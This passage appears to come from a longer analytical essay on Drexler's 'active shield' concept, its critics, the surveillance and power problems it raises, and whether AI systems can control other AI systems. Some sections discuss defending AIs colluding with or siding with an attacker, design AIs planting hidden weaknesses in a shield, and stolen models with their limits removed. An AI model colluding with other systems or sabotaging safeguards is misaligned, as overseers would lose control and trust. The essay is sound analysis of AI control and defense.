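A shield could also fail by attacking something harmless. The computer scientist Bill Joy raised this objection in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Drexler had compared shields to an immune system, and Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack their own body. He thought nothing could prevent a shield from attacking the biosphere in the same way. Joy concluded that shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop, and that people should give up the most dangerous research instead.

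In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that nobody would argue people would be better off without an immune system because it can cause autoimmune disease, since they would soon die without one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the risk of autoimmunity settles the matter. But people need immune systems because germs are everywhere, whereas nobody has yet built a replicator that could eat the biosphere. Whether a shield would be worth its risks depends on how likely such replicators are. The comparison also shares a weakness with Drexler's own precedents, since there is only one biosphere for a shield to damage.

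A shield would almost inevitably make some mistakes, because it would have so much to examine. The Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria. A shield that wrongly attacked one in a trillion trillion would still attack a million of them, which would do no harm if the mistakes were scattered. The danger is that a shield whose defenders multiply when they find an enemy could make a systematic error, such as mistaking a whole species for a threat. An attacker might provoke this error by making replicators that resemble a crop or a common soil microbe, so that the shield would destroy the real one.

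In *The Superswarm Option* (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal". He took them to be weapons of mass destruction controlled by an impartial nonhuman intelligence that would have to be infallible. Chapter 11 requires neither such weapons nor such an intelligence, and the defenders it describes are more like white blood cells. So is Marlow's alternative, a "superswarm" of simple machines spread through the air, the oceans and the ground, programmed to dismantle hostile replicators and to multiply when they found any.

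Marlow's main contribution is the alarm. Replicators might destroy nearby members of the swarm before they could send a warning, so every member would continually broadcast that all was well, and its neighbors would attack if the signal stopped, weakened or was jammed. The swarm would have no central command, partly because an enemy could capture one, and partly so that healthy parts could attack any part that went wrong.

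An alarm that responds to silence is hard to suppress, but a forest fire or a volcanic eruption could easily set it off by accident, because it would also silence many members at once. Marlow thinks false alarms would do little damage because the superswarm would dismantle only hostile machines. However, it would also use material from its surroundings to multiply, and he warns that it would need careful priorities to avoid consuming people and other living things. He says that a rogue swarm could not possibly win if the superswarm could recognize impostors, but telling friend from enemy is a large part of the problem. If the superswarm itself went rogue on a large scale, he admits, "there will be no stopping it". Decentralization would help if a few members broke down, but not if there were a mistake in the program they all shared.

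### Power and surveillance

Even a shield that never made a mistake would have to watch for replicators wherever someone might build them, and somebody would have to decide what it looked for. Drexler expects the leading force to hold more power than anyone in history. In chapter 12 he calls this a new version of an old problem, which liberal democracy already has ways to handle: representative government, free speech, due process and the rule of law. He wants effective checks and balances, with the purposes and methods of the institutions in charge open to public scrutiny. The free press, researchers and activists would help keep the bureaucracies under control.

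The public would also need a way to judge technical claims. In chapter 13 Drexler lists "Will this active shield system be safe and secure?" among the disputes to come. He complains that expert committees meet in secret and that their opponents recruit other experts. He instead favors procedures somewhat like a court's, in which advocates for each side argue over the facts. This would make it harder to hide the shield's weaknesses from an enemy, and Drexler leaves open how well such procedures could work for secret information.

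Drexler bases his case that institutions can cope largely on their record with nuclear weapons. He writes that democratic governments can already "blast continents", and that people live with this because those governments are "fairly tame and stable". No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, which he attributes to the attention people paid to reliability. The Foresight Institute attributes the same history mostly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov overruled a Soviet submarine captain who wanted to fire nuclear weapons at American ships. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov disregarded a Soviet warning system that had falsely reported five incoming missiles.

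Both stories are also reasons to keep people involved in the decision. A shield that takes no orders can't obey a reckless general, but it also has no officer who can refuse to act. The Foresight Institute argues that human enforcers provide a resistance to corrupt orders that machines lack, and it expects governments to deploy automated forces before anyone knows how to build in that resistance. Drexler's own account of tyranny adds to the worry, because a state that no longer needed its people as workers would have less reason to respect the democratic checks he relies on.

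Refusing to build shields wouldn't remove the need for surveillance. Joy acknowledged that enforcing a ban would require verification on an unprecedented scale and would reduce privacy. With either a shield or a ban, inspectors would be looking for dangerous work in small laboratories full of general-purpose equipment, and possibly in people's homes.

### Dividing up the shield

In *Gaming the Future*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, warns that cheap technology may let a few people kill everyone, but that a world government strong enough to prevent this would attract anyone who wanted to abuse its power. It proposes a multipolar active shield, meant to provide protection without concentrating power. The shield's separately controlled parts would watch one another as well as everyone else, and if one part attacked illegitimately, the others would combine to overpower it.

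The monitoring would run on encrypted data. Sensors would gather information about dangerous technologies, and software would examine it and reveal only what met criteria the parties had agreed on beforehand. The system would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives but reveals nothing else about its contents. Some of the necessary mathematics exists. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't read, and existing systems use it to report whether a photograph shows a suspect's face. Zero-knowledge proofs could let the network prove that it had followed the agreed criteria without disclosing the data.

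The chapter's historical example is discouraging. ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency, would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The technology was available, but the agency whose access it would have limited canceled the project and eventually used a system without those protections.

Mutual policing also works less well for surveillance than for force. The other parts of the shield can detect an attack by one part, but they may never detect one that secretly passes private information to its owner, and the Foresight Institute admits that this is hard to prevent. The system would also depend on trustworthy sensors, since encryption can't correct a false reading.

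Even if one part of the shield attacks openly, the other parts can stop it only if they are stronger and willing to act. A coalition holding most of the shield's strength could do as it liked. The parts would also need to run different software, or a single flaw could disable them all. The chapter also calls for everyone to agree on a common set of open rules. Both aims could be met if each party wrote its own program for the same rules, although a mistake in the rules would still affect every part.

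Getting from the present world to this arrangement may be the hardest problem. The Foresight Institute admits to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". The United States and China would have to give up considerable military power, and either one that could build a restrained shield could just as easily build an unrestrained one. The chapter proposes that all parties deploy their parts at the same time. But once several countries had designs ready, each might strike for fear that another would deploy first. The chapter says, "We have no simple answer to this problem," but suggests defense pacts, trade and contact between scientists to make a strike less tempting.

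Simultaneous deployment would also mean waiting for the slowest party or helping it catch up. But Drexler's case that defense can win depends on the leading force staying ahead, and its lead shrinks as it shares more to reassure its rivals.

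## Does the argument carry over to hostile AI?

Chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation* treat both advanced AI and replicators as dangers, but nearly all of Drexler's case for shields is about replicators. He addresses how to defend against hostile AI only in a sketch of how to make AI trustworthy, a one-sentence analogy and a note.

### The claim of 1986

Drexler expected an advanced AI to combine many simpler parts. Some would make shaky guesses, and others would discard most of the bad ones. Still others would act as a conscience by rejecting actions on ethical grounds. With so many parts, designers could use redundancy and design diversity, as he recommends for bridges. He cites William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, who suggested modeling AI programs on the scientific community, where some people propose ideas and others support or criticize them. He concludes that people can apparently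 make AI systems trustworthy, "at least by human standards", and that people will use these systems to check and balance one another.

Drexler ends his argument that shields are possible with an analogy. He says that the scientific method defends minds against nonsense and that courts defend societies against the power of other institutions. Such examples, he writes, also suggest "that AI systems can control AI systems". In a note he adds that not every AI has to be trustworthy, as long as some are and they help people prepare for the rest.

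Drexler's argument has much less support for AI than for replicators. With replicators, he could point to molecular machines that have held off other molecular machines for a billion years. His precedent for controlling AI is courts and governments, which consist of people who think at about the same speed and depend on one another's cooperation. Neither condition might be true of an AI and whatever is trying to control it.

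The tactics for buying time also work poorly against hostile AI. Drexler thought replicators would be easy to contain because simple ones "will have no intelligence". A sealed assembler laboratory destroys its contents but lets information out, so it would not contain an AI program, which is information. An AI service that refuses dangerous requests is roughly like a limited assembler, but anyone who steals the underlying model may be able to remove the limits.

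Diversity protects against mistakes that the parts make independently. AI systems trained on similar data by similar methods may share a flaw, in which case a defending AI could miss what the attacking one exploits. The defending AI could also side with the attacker. Unlike a white blood cell, an AI capable enough to judge another AI's plans might find that those plans suit its own goals.

The problem also affects shields against replicators, because Drexler relies on fast automated design systems to invent those shields. If the systems were untrustworthy, they could build a weakness into the shield that no human engineer would find. So people would need trustworthy AI before they could safely build the shield he describes.

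### Which should come first?

In January 2001, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for future-technology enthusiasts, argued about this order of events. John Marlow, apparently the novelist who later proposed the superswarm, objected to creating something smarter than people "and then handing it all the weapons". Yudkowsky replied that handing them all to a human would be worse, since everyone knows what humans do with weapons.

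Yudkowsky also argued that people would have to deal with superhuman intelligence eventually, whatever they did about nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would face two risks, because a successful shield would not give them a safe AI. If superhuman AI came first and was benevolent, it could help them deal with nanotechnology, so they would face only one.

The comparison assumes that people are equally likely to make AI safe in either order. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of surviving nanotechnology without help from superhuman AI, and a 50 percent chance of making superhuman AI safe. Their chance of surviving both is then 40 percent if nanotechnology comes first and nearly 50 percent if AI does. But if some years behind a working shield raised the chance of safe AI to 70 percent, their chance of surviving both would be 56 percent with nanotechnology first, which would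 make that the better order.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on a benevolent AI protecting people from one another. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that work on making AI safe will provide that protection. He argues that, whether or not an AI escapes control, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence will confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. In his view, much work on alignment, which tries to make AI do what people intend, may speed up dangerous capabilities and leave the world just as vulnerable. If he is right, people would still need defenses after someone had worked out how to make AI safe.

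Two days after the first exchange, Marlow quoted chapters 11 and 12 to support his reading that Drexler wanted AI to control the shields and their superior weapons. Another member, Michael Butler, pointed out that Drexler wrote of "AI systems" in the plural and that not every AI has to be superintelligent. For some purposes, he thought, "smart enough is possibly much safer than too smart". Butler's reading fits the book better, but it leaves open what to do if the attacker is smarter.

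### A world full of AI services

Drexler gave a fuller answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He objects to the usual picture of a superintelligent AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including research on better AI.

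According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on the blog Slate Star Codex, Drexler assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous agent and agrees that this could go very badly. He hopes that by then people will have superintelligent services to help contain the agent. Some would detect the anomalies it causes, and others would plan how to get rid of it.

This reverses the order of events in Drexler's 1986 scenario. There, dangerous replicators would arrive before the shield, creating a period of vulnerability, but here the defenders are already at work when the attacker appears. That would be a large improvement if powerful agents do come late. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model of AI development fitted reality quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. Companies have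 since started selling systems they call agents. In his view these mostly organize bounded tasks, but someone who wanted an agent with open-ended goals could start from the same models.

Drexler also addressed the worry that defending AIs might join the attacker. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) quotes the 2019 report's argument that collusion becomes harder as the participants differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles. Auditors, competitors and teams that look for flaws have different jobs, some of which involve catching the others. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of his recent articles, he adds that designers can restrict communication between the systems and ensure that no single one is critical. People could then use very capable AI for safety work without trusting any particular system.

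This is a better argument than the analogy with institutions because it specifies conditions that designers can try to create, though they are demanding. Two systems that deal only with each other may do better by cooperating than by competing, so the group has to be large and varied. Thousands of copies of one AI model don't make it varied, for the same reason that identical defenders count as a single defense in Lohn's model. If a company bought its worker, monitor and auditor from one developer, all three might share the same flaws.

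*Drexler on AI Risk*, an online discussion of the 2019 report, raises the objection that one country could use AI services to dominate others. If the United States invented much better hardware for neural networks and kept it secret, other countries could steal the software but couldn't run it, so the United States could dominate them with relative impunity. The variety of services that protects people from a power-seeking AI doesn't protect them from a power-seeking owner of those services.

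### Drexler's recent plan for defense

Since 2024 Drexler has addressed that problem in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*, where he no longer relies on one side getting ahead. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) argues that no country can be confident of winning an AI arms race, because nobody can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons rivals will develop or how a war between AI-equipped forces would end. He expects this uncertainty to push rivals toward agreement late in the race. They would then use AI to design, build and verify defensive systems in enormous numbers.

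Drexler considers the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attackers and defenders deploy on roughly the same scale. Even if one attacking machine can beat one defending machine, a thousand defenders might stop it. An agreement could keep offensive forces small while each side built defenses on a scale that nobody can afford today. The defender's advantage would then come from an agreed superiority in numbers, rather than mainly from a head start, as in his 1986 argument.

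Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, illustrates the incentives with a table of payoffs. If two powers cooperate on defense, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek domination, either could end up with 100 or −100.

For a power with an even chance of winning, the race has an expected value of zero, far below the 95 for cooperation. It would need more than a 97.5 percent chance of victory to prefer racing. Drexler says that with mutual confidence and informed, rational choice, states would cooperate. But under the same assumptions, a state gains by cheating, since dominating a cooperative rival is worth 100 instead of 95, and racing against a rival that races is better than surrendering. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does.

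The plan therefore depends heavily on verification. If discovery sent both sides back to an even race, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passed 5 percent. Drexler admits in a footnote that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If a government valued victory at 200, an even race would be worth 50 to it, and inspectors would need a better than 70 percent chance of catching it before it won.

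The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states are safest when defense has the advantage and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI could achieve both, through weapons with precise, verifiable limits. He also expects arms makers to accept the change because much of their offensive technology would be useful for defense. This overlap should make the transition easier, but it would also make it easier to return to offensive weapons.

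He is very confident on the technical question, and writes that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and stops anyone from making a pandemic organism. He acknowledges that this sounds dystopian. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes to limit such monitoring by redacting data, filtering queries and restricting how much anyone can learn at once. The claim is hard to test because any failure could mean that the AI was not properly positioned. Most of the difficulty is in getting the AI into position everywhere, before an attacker acts and with rivals' consent.

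### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a less centralized approach in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with technology's enthusiasts that it has mostly done good, but thought AI dangerous enough that people should choose which technologies to speed up. His policy of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, favors those that make defense easier. He describes four areas:

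- large-scale physical defense, including infrastructure that keeps working through wars and disasters;
- protection against disease, through cleaner air, early detection and vaccines;
- cyber defense, where reasonable people would agree who the attacker is;
- information defense, where they might not, which includes tools that help people judge disputed claims.

Buterin wants these defenses to work without a central authority, since an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped a decentralized society survive among stronger neighbors. Drexler had compared his missile shield to a mountain range for a similar reason, but this doesn't show that Buterin got the idea from him.

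| | Active shield (1986) | Drexler's recent plan | Defensive acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds it? | The leading force, preferably democracies with Soviet partners | Rival powers in coordination | Companies, researchers and volunteers in many countries |
| Who controls it? | Open institutions with checks and balances | Each power, subject to verification by the others | Mostly the people who use it |
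| Does it need a temporary monopoly? | Yes, to stop rivals from catching up | No | No |

Many of Buterin's defenses are what Drexler would have called walls. Nobody has to worry about whom an air filter might attack, and people can install one without asking a rival government. But a wall can't respond when an attacker finds a way around it. d/acc also has nothing like the leading force to make sure the defenses are ready in time.

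Buterin concedes much of this. In 2023 he was unsure that a world of many competing AIs would stay balanced. In his 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, he considered the possibility of superintelligence arriving within a few years, before the defenses were ready. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he favored having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorization, which would apply to every chip or none.

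This is close to the "selective, intelligently targeted delay" that Drexler wanted in 1986. It also departs considerably from decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. The all-or-nothing rule would at least prevent them from switching off one country's chips but not another's.

### Does AI favor attack?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that spreading powerful AI widely would not let defenders keep up with attackers. An engineered virus could spread faster than people could develop and distribute a vaccine. Operators of power grids and water systems often leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because they can't interrupt service or the supplier has gone out of business. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that states keep the most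 capable models away from rogue actors and deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

A reader's reply on the discussion page *From Leviathan to Guardian* argues that restricting models can't be the main approach, because they are too easy to copy and too useful. It adds that biological weapons are easier to defend against than nuclear ones. There is good reason to think so, since a virus has to travel from person to person, and clean air or a good mask can stop it before anyone has identified it. Drexler's point about scale also applies, because a country could install air filters in every public building while an attacker worked with one small laboratory.

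The reply is less convincing for infrastructure. AI can find a flaw in a control system and write a patch, but somebody still has to install it on old equipment that can't be switched off. Attackers can exploit the flaw while the patch waits for scheduled maintenance.

*AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that defending AI has to obey the law, while attacking AI does not. It also warns that an attacker who wins in a single domain, such as cybersecurity or biosecurity, may be able to break the whole defense. Lohn's layers favor the defender because an attacker has to get through all of them, but separate domains favor the attacker, who may need to win in only one. If four independent domains each had a 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one failed would be about 19 percent.

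The evidence so far does not support a general answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, judged it uncertain whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. The answer may depend on how quickly each side adopts AI, as well as on what the models can do.
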